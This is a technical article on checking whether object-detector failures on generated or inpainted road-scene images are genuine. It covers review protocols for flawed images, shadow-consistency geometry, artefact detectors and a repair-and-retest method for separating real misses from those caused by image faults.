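The team also made four versions of the hybrid set with different generator settings and counted the misses in each scene. A few scenes produced misses almost every time, and most produced none. The counts from any two versions correlated at 0.90 to 0.96.

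The objects in each scene varied at random, so flaws in individual objects should have spread the misses more evenly. The cause is more likely something that all the images of a scene share.

The street itself could cause this, but the four versions of a scene also share a mask, a label and an inpainting model. If the model always paints something tiny and blurred when the mask is small and dark, the same scenes will produce misses in every version.

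The real photographs help because they contain no generated pixels. Misses on them correlated with misses on the generated versions at 0.44 to 0.61. This correlation is moderate, but it could hardly have been very high, because each scene has only one real photograph, which is either a hit or a miss. Some scenes seem to be hard regardless of what is on the road.

To separate the effect of the scene from that of the position, the team took several scenes and made 2,000 copies of each, adding a random object at a random place on the road in each copy, always with a mask of 100 by 130 pixels. Grounding DINO's misses clustered in particular areas. Even in scenes where it had missed most objects at the original position, it found nearly all of them in some other areas. The misses also clustered in a NuImages scene when the object was always a robot, so position seems to matter more than the kind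 of object.

The clusters moved when the team changed the prompt or the detector. Where one detector finds the objects and another doesn't, the objects are presumably there. Areas where every detector fails are harder to interpret. Ilyas and colleagues later reported that inpainting on an empty stretch of road sometimes produces no object, and the earlier study mentions no hand sorting of the 2,000-image sets. If the model tends to leave bare asphalt in one part of a scene, the result looks the same as a blind spot in the detector. Looking at 50 images from each cluster could show whether this happened. Placing real objects at those spots, which the team has proposed for future work, would be a better test because it would not rely on the generator.

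### Five reasons to reject an edited vehicle

A stricter sort needs written reasons for rejecting an image. In September 2026, Stein, Eker and colleagues published a set of them in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They used image editors to add camouflage to photographs of military vehicles, as training data for a detector related to Grounding DINO. They rejected an image for any of five faults:

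- invented parts, such as an extra vehicle or a guess at something hidden from view
- a badly deformed silhouette
- incomplete rendering, as when one edit removed a gun barrel
- vehicles or objects merged together
- camouflage in a physically impossible place

About 10% of the images failed inspection. Stein and colleagues trained detectors on either the sorted or the unsorted images from three editors, mixed with real photographs in four proportions, and tested them on real camouflaged vehicles. Sorting raised the score in six of the 12 comparisons and lowered it in the other six. With the best editor and mixture, mean average precision was 69.9 without sorting and 67.1 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that sorting had no meaningful effect.

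Sorting can still be useful for test images. A few faulty pictures among many have little influence on training, but they can make up most of a list of failures.

Detectors trained only on images from the editor Flux.2 scored 28.4 on real vehicles without camouflage, compared with 86.6 for those trained on real photographs. Stein and colleagues blame artefacts that the detectors had learned to rely on. The score was 25.9 after the images were sorted by hand, so a visual check did not remove the cause. The absence of plain vehicles from the training images doesn't fully explain the low score, because detectors trained only on the other editor's camouflaged images scored 72.4. The team noticed that Flux rendered camouflage more sharply than the photograph around it, but blurring the images raised the score only to 32.8.

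Reviewers also tend to look at the object that changed. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) shows that inpainting with Stable Diffusion alters the unmasked parts of an image too. People are unlikely to see these changes, but the round-trip control can measure how a detector responds to them.

### How to sort test images by hand

Reviewers should check the images the detector handled correctly as well as those it missed. Suppose they find a fault in 30% of Grounding DINO's 582 misses and discard those images. The miss rate falls from 16.4% to 12.1%, which makes it look as if faults caused many of the misses. But if 30% of the 2,957 successes have the same faults, discarding those too brings the rate back to 16.4%, and the faults made no difference. If there are too many images to check, reviewers can check a random sample from each group.

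*VisionFoundry* (2026) reports an audit of this kind for an automatic filter that selects generated training images. People checked all 140 candidates. The filter had accepted 100 images, one of them wrongly, and rejected 40, 10 of them wrongly. Checking only the accepted images would have missed the wrong rejections and made the filter look almost perfect.

The reviewers shouldn't know what the detector did. Someone who knows that it missed an object may look harder for a reason to excuse the miss, or less hard if the team is hoping for an interesting failure. Medicine has the same problem when doctors compare a new test with an established one. *Prediction of pre-eclampsia*, a protocol for reviewing such studies, counts blinding as adequate if the people reading each result didn't know the other. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, the STARD 2015 reporting standard also covers whether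 the readers were blinded. For generated images, it is enough to mix hits and misses in random order and hide the detector's boxes and scores.

Each reviewer should name the object and draw a box around it before seeing the prompt or the old label. Panev and colleagues cite estimates that drawing a box takes about 26 seconds and approving one proposed by a program takes one second. Drawing new boxes for all 3,539 hybrids would take one person about 26 hours, which seems worth the time to learn how many of the misses are real. For their own aerial images, which each contain many vehicles, Panev and colleagues had people approve or reject proposed boxes. They used general vision-language models to propose the boxes because a trained detector could pass on its own biases. But a vehicle with no proposed box gets no label, so the test can't count it as missed.

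A detector shouldn't replace human reviewers. For *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (Yang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), people checked whether the requested object had appeared in 1,000 inpainted images. Grounding DINO detected only 39% of the objects that people accepted. YOLOv8x, which the team chose as its filter, detected 68%. If YOLOv8x were also the model under test, the filter would already have removed every image in which it missed the object.

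The list of faults has to be written before the sorting starts. The five reasons for rejecting vehicles are a good basis, but inpainted obstacles need two more, one for an empty patch and one for a new object of the same kind as the one it was meant to replace. The second is easy to overlook because the picture looks fine. When Ilyas and colleagues asked for something else in place of 9,952 cars, the model painted another car 1,307 times. The list should also cover what doesn't count as a fault, such as darkness, fog or an odd pose. Real photographs help the reviewer compare. In *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026), the reviewer saw real damaged insulators next to each generated one.

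One reviewer is enough to catch missing objects, but finer faults need several, and the team should measure how well they agree. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) asked six people to judge artefacts in images from three generators. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.39 when the six rated each image from 1 to 5. It was 0.82 when they painted over the faulty regions instead, and four people were then enough for a stable result. The second figure slightly overstates agreement because it compares only how much of the image each person marked. Two people who marked different hands of the same size would count as agreeing, so a team that sorts test images should check that the marks overlap.

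People will still disagree about some images. In *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026), 12 annotators worked from a written scheme with seven categories, and different people reviewed each image in three rounds. Even so, a small share of the marked faults remained disputed. Riccio and Tonella left disputed images out of their 220-assessor study, but it is safer to keep them as a separate group and calculate the miss rate with and without them.

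A fault in a missed image may not have caused the miss. The hybrid set is unusually good for checking this because it has about 20 images of each scene, all with the same street, mask and position. In scenes where Grounding DINO found some hybrids and missed others, reviewers could compare the two groups. If the missed hybrids have more faults or are smaller, the street can't be the reason for the difference.

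## Implausible shadows and automatic artefact detectors

A reviewer who sorts images by eye can easily miss a wrong shadow, because it may look natural until someone compares it with the rest of the scene. Checking the geometry is stricter than sorting by eye.

### Where the lines must meet

A lamp, the top of a post and the tip of the post's shadow lie on one straight line, and a camera keeps that line straight unless the lens distorts it. So if a single light casts all the shadows in a picture, every line through a point on an object and the matching point of its shadow must pass through the light's position in the image, which is often outside the frame. When the sun is behind the camera, the lines meet beyond the shadows instead of above the objects, and when it shines exactly from the side, they are parallel.

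Suppose three people of the same height stand side by side on flat ground in a picture 680 pixels high. The table gives positions in pixels from the bottom left corner.

| Person | Top of the head | Tip of the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | (200, 300) | (100, 200) |
| Ben | (500, 300) | (450, 200) |
| Cleo | (650, 300) | (700, 200) |

Ann's line, y = x + 100, and Ben's line, y = 2x − 700, meet at (800, 900), which is 220 pixels above the top edge. Cleo's line, y = 1,600 − 2x, reaches that height at x = 350, which is 450 pixels to the left of the meeting point, so one sun can't cast all three shadows. Any two of the lines cross somewhere, though, so we can't tell from these three alone which shadow is wrong. If the line from a lamp post to its shadow also passed through (800, 900), Cleo's shadow would probably be the wrong one, and its tip should be at (625, 200).

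Two people's shadows can lean at different angles in an image and both be correct, so a program can't find errors just by comparing angles. A rule that assumes a single light source also doesn't apply to a street at night, where several lamps may each cast a shadow of the same person.

### Recognising generated images from masks alone

*Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (Sarkar, Mai and colleagues, 2023) tests whether generated images break such rules often enough to be detected. To exclude easier clues, the researchers first trained an ordinary image classifier to separate real photographs from images made by the generator Kandinsky 3. For their hardest tests, they kept only pictures on which this classifier did no better than chance or gave the wrong answer, so texture and colour were unlikely to explain the results.

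They then trained three more classifiers that never received the pictures. One received only masks of the objects and shadows that a program had found, another received straight lines, and the third received an estimate of the perspective. On a mixture of indoor and outdoor scenes, the classifier that received the masks had an AUC of 0.80, while the ordinary classifier had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance.

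The classifiers also worked on images from Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly, which were not in their training data, but failed on images from DeepFloyd. The published counts imply that the shadow classifier recognised 65% of the hard indoor images from Stable Diffusion XL and 59% of the outdoor ones. The real outdoor scenes came from collections of street-level photographs, so the result is also relevant to road images.

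A mask also shows how many objects a picture contains, how large they are and where they stand, so a generator that tends to put one object in the middle would be recognisable from its masks even if every shadow were perfect. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics of the masks and lines beat chance, although the trained classifiers did better. Some of their examples clearly show shadows that point in incompatible directions, such as two chairs in one room lit from different sides. But the scores don't measure what share of generated images contains an impossible shadow.

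### Light direction in newer generators

Better generators have not clearly solved the problem. In *Shedding Light*, Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 image models released over four years to add matte grey spheres to indoor photographs. The original photographs contained real spheres lit by a flash, so the team could compare the light direction on the generated sphere with the true one.

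The median error ranged from 11 degrees for FLUX.1 Fill, released in November 2024, to 35 degrees for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The later FLUX.2 [dev] was less accurate than FLUX.1 Fill, with an error of about 16 degrees. Models with more parameters were no more accurate.

Without the three worst models, the median error also varied with the direction of the light, from about 12 degrees for light from the front to 42 degrees for light from above and behind the sphere. A low sun ahead of a car lights pedestrians from behind, and engineers may well want to generate such scenes because real photographs of them are hard to collect. The study measured shading on indoor spheres, so it is only indirect evidence about shadows on a road.

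People sorting images probably won't catch most of these errors. Giroux and colleagues cite experiments in which people began to notice inconsistent lighting at differences of roughly 30 to 40 degrees, and nearly every model they tested had a smaller median error than that.

### Vision-language models as judges of shadows

If people overlook these errors, a tester might ask a vision-language model to look for them. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such models on 458 scenes made from real photographs. They cut out an object with its shadow and made three versions of each scene. One had the correct shadow and one had no shadow. In the third, they mirrored the object and its shadow but not the background, so the shadow no longer fitted the light. The table shows the best result of any model on each task.

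| Task | Chance | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a visible shadow falls left or right | 50% | 92.4% | 97.6% |
| Say where a removed shadow should fall (three options) | 33.3% | 50.8% | 85.7% |
| Pick the correct shadow from two images | 50% | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Say whether the shadow in one image fits the scene | 50% | 52.7% | 92.6% |

So the models can describe a shadow but can hardly judge whether it is right. On the last task, most of them gave the same answer to nearly every image. Instructions to reason step by step didn't help. The models did better when choosing between an image with the right shadow and one with no shadow, and the open models chose correctly 80% of the time on average. A vision-language model may therefore catch a missing shadow, but it will probably accept one that points the wrong way. That weakens checks like the one in *Systematic Discovery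 of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, which instructed two such models to consider shadows.

An image generator can be better at drawing shadows than vision-language models are at judging them. When Morita and colleagues had the editor FLUX.1-Kontext add the missing shadow, three annotators found that it pointed the right way in 85.9% of scenes. When the open vision-language models could compare the two candidate images with the editor's version, their average on the two-image task rose from 51.4% to 73.5%, and the best model reached 89.6%.

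This can be consistent with the errors of 11 to 35 degrees on the grey spheres, because Morita and colleagues mostly worked with broad directions such as left and right, and a shadow can fall on the correct side and still be 20 degrees off. A tester who uses an editor as a reference should also choose one unrelated to the generator that made the test image, or both may draw the same wrong shadow.

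### Do wrong shadows make object detectors fail?

These three studies show that generators get light and shadow wrong. None of them ran an object detector on the same scene with different shadows, so it is much less clear that implausible shadows make detectors miss objects.

In the test with inpainted street obstacles, Grounding DINO found over 90% of the plain ovals, although a flat oval casts no shadow. This suggests that a detector can find something that contrasts with the road even without a shadow. A misplaced shadow could do more harm. Two guesses are that the detector boxes the dark patch as a separate object, or that it extends a pedestrian's box to include the patch until the box no longer matches the label.

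Images for a direct test already exist. Besides the mirrored scenes, Morita and colleagues made 1,374 edits that turned only the shadow and left every pixel of the object unchanged. Annotators judged 98 of these free of visible faults. An engineer could run an object detector on the 98 and on the versions with the correct shadow. If the detector found every object in both sets, wrong shadows would probably cause misses in no more than 3% of such images. The engineer would also need to count false detections around the shadow.

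### Why real-or-generated classifiers make poor filters

A perfect real-or-generated classifier would reject every test image here, faulty or not, because all of them are generated. To remove only the faulty ones, a tester could reject the images that the classifier is most certain are generated. This would work if the classifier's certainty rose with the number of visible faults.

The evidence suggests that classifiers trained to tell generated images from real ones don't rely on the flaws people see. In *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Image Synthesis Tasks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) had people mark the faulty regions in generated images, then compared these with the regions that most influenced one such classifier. For images made from text prompts, the overlap (intersection over union, IoU) was 0.5%. It was 2.7% for a second classifier, which judges small patches of an image.

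*Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* supports this with newer generators. It tested seven real-or-generated classifiers and found that they were not consistently better at recognising generated images with visible faults than those without. One classifier concentrated on smooth areas of background. Even a model trained both to mark faults and to recognise generated images relied heavily on features other than the faults for the second task.

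Such classifiers probably respond to signals like the decoder's frequency traces. A classifier used as a filter could reject a plausible picture of a pedestrian because of its fine texture and keep one in which the pedestrian has three legs.

### Models trained to mark faults

Artefact detectors learn from faults that people have marked in images. Zhang and colleagues collected 10,168 images from ten kinds of generation and editing task, including inpainting, and had people outline the faulty regions, which took about a minute per image. They then trained a segmentation model on most of these images.

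*Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) presents the Human Artifact Detection Models (HADM), which detect faults only in human figures. One model draws boxes around malformed body parts, such as a misshapen hand, and the other draws boxes around whole figures with a missing or extra part. Both are themselves object detectors, whose classes are types of fault. Their training data also included real photographs of people, with no faults marked, to reduce false alarms.

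Kang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *LEGION*, built an artefact detector around a large language model, so that it can explain each fault in words as well as outline it. Their annotators sorted the faults into three categories:

- **Physics** covers wrong shadows, reflections and light sources, objects that float, and errors of perspective.
- **Structure** covers deformed or lopsided objects, missing or extra parts, things that make no sense in the scene, and unreadable text.
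- **Distortion** covers unnatural colour and texture, noise, blur, and a cartoonish or painted look.

In this scheme, shadow faults fall under physics and texture faults under distortion. A car that extends past its own outline would probably fall under structure. If nobody can see frequency faults, they fit none of the categories, and an artefact detector trained on faults that people have marked will learn to find them only by accident.

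The table compares these models with one that *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* trained in 2026. The rows use different measures, so they are not a ranking. IoU is the overlap with the human marks, and AP50 is average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5. F1 combines the share of the model's marks that are right with the share of the faulty area that the model found. All three run from 0 to 100.

| Artefact detector | Images with human marks or checks | Familiar sources | Unfamiliar sources |
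|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,168 | IoU 20 for text-to-image, 42 for inpainting | IoU 7 for Stable Diffusion 2.0, 16 for Diffusion Transformer |
| HADM (Wang and colleagues) | 37,554 | AP50 43 for malformed parts, 24 for missing or extra ones | not scored |
| LEGION | 12,236 | F1 25 to 39, depending on the subject | F1 17 on two other collections |
| *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* | 3,035 | F1 43 (five familiar and eight unfamiliar generators together) | no separate score |

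Detectors perform worse on unfamiliar generators, but a few marked images from the new generator can recover some of the loss. When Zhang and colleagues gave their model as few as ten, its IoU rose from 16 to 32 for Diffusion Transformer but only from 7 to 11 for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and it fell from 46 to 41 for StyleGAN3. RichHF-18K, one of LEGION's two outside collections, also supplied some of LEGION's own images, so the lower score there may partly reflect a different style of marking.

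The artefact detector HADM did worse on better generators, even when it had trained on their images. For malformed parts, its AP50 was 71 on DALL-E 2 and 17 on DALL-E 3, which makes fewer and subtler errors. For four generators that HADM had not trained on, Wang and colleagues only counted the boxes it drew around suspected artefacts. It averaged ten boxes per image for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and one for every two images for FLUX.1-dev. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to better images, but HADM would also draw fewer boxes if it missed the newer generator's faults.

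Artefact detectors are worse at finding implausible shadows than their overall scores suggest. Only 6% of the faults that LEGION's annotators marked were physics faults, while 89% were structural. The detector from *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* marked about half of the faulty area for distorted edges or shapes, 9% for textures and 0.3% for physics faults. A tester who relies on this detector will miss almost every impossible shadow or reflection.

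False alarms are a different problem because they can remove conditions that a test is meant to cover. Zhang and colleagues' model marked nothing in most of the real photographs they ran it on, but it did mark a tattooed arm and a motion-blurred tennis racket. HADM drew about one box for every nine real portraits, including one around a hand in a complicated pose. Wang and colleagues advise against using HADM on pictures of real people because it may misjudge those with unusual physical characteristics. The same risk would apply to a generated picture of someone who has lost a leg. A filter that discarded such pictures would leave a pedestrian detector untested on people it has to find.

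Vision-language models are currently a poor substitute. In 2024 tests, GPT-4o did little better than chance at ranking the faults in human figures in images from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and example images with the faults highlighted didn't help. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) is a newer test of whether such models can detect, locate and explain an obvious fault.

### What AUTHENTICATION's comparison can support

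AUTHENTICATION, the pipeline whose similarity scores were discussed with the checks on composed scenes, used none of these tools. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, changed the image at each denoising step in whatever direction increased an object detector's error. This process can increase the error by adding fog or something that no camera would record, so they needed to show that the failures were realistic.

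The team's evidence is that the failing images were about as similar to the original photograph as the rest. The count of five failing images assumes that the 6.58% failure rate refers to the 76 images compared. But the team never says so, and elsewhere describes 81 failing car images. If the rate included those, the full set would have about 1,230 images. In a note under the similarity scores, the team also calls the compared images failures, which would leave no non-failing images to compare them with. The team doesn't give separate scores for failing and non-failing images, so readers can't resolve these inconsistencies.

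With five failing images, the comparison would have had an 80% chance of finding a difference only if the two groups' averages were about 1.3 standard deviations apart. Even if a reviewer had inspected all five images and found no faults, as many as 45% of all such failures could still contain one. With 81 faultless images, that limit would be under 4%.

The comparison may also have left out the most important failures. The lowest confidence listed for the car is 0.58, so if that figure covers all 76 images, the detector found the car in every one. But it missed the car in 46 of the 81 failing images the team describes elsewhere.

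All 76 images scored between 0.19 and 0.26 on SSIM, which measures similarity to the original on a scale where 1 means identical. SSIM wouldn't measure realism even with a larger group, because any new background lowers the score.

Zarei and colleagues also found that failures persisted when they recoloured the car, changed the season or turned the image into a video, so the errors don't depend on one exact set of pixels. But these edits are designed to preserve much of the picture, and the video model builds on the first frame, so a fault in the original image could easily survive along with the failure.

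Some of the failures may well be genuine, since the failing images often had low contrast, fog or autumn foliage, and fog makes real cars hard to see too. One false detection and two misclassifications are more suspicious, because heat maps of the detector's attention highlighted an unnatural object in each scene.

### Repairing the fault and testing again

When faults are common, even an obvious one is weak evidence of what caused a failure. In HADM's validation set, annotators found at least one fault in 70% of images (2,917 of 4,180). At that rate, a reviewer could expect to find a fault in about seven in ten failing images even if unusual poses had caused every failure.

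Plausible explanations are also easy to produce. Zarei and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain the detector's errors from heat maps without telling it whether the detector had made any. For car images without failures, GPT-4o correctly reported no error only 17% of the time.

A stronger test is to remove the suspected cause. Say a detector misses a generated pedestrian whose shadow points the wrong way. An engineer could proceed as follows:

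1. **Mark the fault.** A person outlines the shadow, with or without help from an artefact detector.
2. **Repair only that region.** An inpainting model repaints it, and the engineer then copies every pixel outside the region back from the failing image, because inpainting can alter the rest of the picture.
3. **Look at the repair.** Someone who doesn't know the detector's answer checks that the fault has gone and that no new one has appeared.
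4. **Run the object detector again,** and record its confidence as well as whether it found the pedestrian.
5. **Repaint an equal region elsewhere.** This is the control. It should be a faultless patch of road of the same size, at the same distance from the pedestrian, repainted by the same model.
6. **Repeat both with several seeds.**

The control is necessary because any repainting changes the picture, and that alone may be enough for a detector near its threshold to recover. If the detector finds the pedestrian after eight of ten repairs but only one of ten control edits, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005 by Fisher's exact test), and the shadow contributed to the miss in that image. If both kinds of edit work equally often, the detector was probably close to finding the pedestrian anyway. If neither works, the shadow alone did not cause the miss, but it may have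 done so in combination with something else, which a change in the detector's confidence could reveal.

Repair is the hardest part. FLUX.1-Kontext corrected the direction of a wrong shadow in 83.2% of scenes, but only 7% of Morita and colleagues' edits to turn a shadow had no visible faults. Those edits were harder than an ordinary repair because the shadow had to keep an unnatural direction. Zhang and colleagues got better faces and hands by cropping closely around the fault before repainting it. Wang and colleagues repainted each fault with 20 seeds and kept the version with the best HADM rating. A tester can do the same, as long as they don't use the object detector under test to choose the version.

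Faults on the object need more care than faults beside it. Repairing a gymnast's bent leg might straighten it, and the detector would then succeed because the pose was easier. The repair should keep the pose, and the control region should also be on the body, for instance on the other leg. If the fault covers most of the object, no comparable region is left to repaint as a control. The engineer could instead copy the fault into a real photograph that the detector handles correctly. If the detector then failed, this would show that the fault can cause a miss, though the test would need its own control to rule out the pasted edges as the cause.

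Zhang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and the LEGION team have already built methods that locate faults in generated images and repair them by inpainting. They judged the results by human preference, a model of human preference, or the artefact detector's own score. None reports the remaining step of running a separate object detector before and after the repair.

Running the test on a whole list of failures would give a rough estimate of how many are spurious. Suppose repairs restored the detection in 40 of AUTHENTICATION's 81 failing car images, and control edits restored it in 12. The marked faults would then account for about 28 of the failures, or 35%. The estimate would miss failures caused by unmarked faults, including invisible traces in the fine texture.
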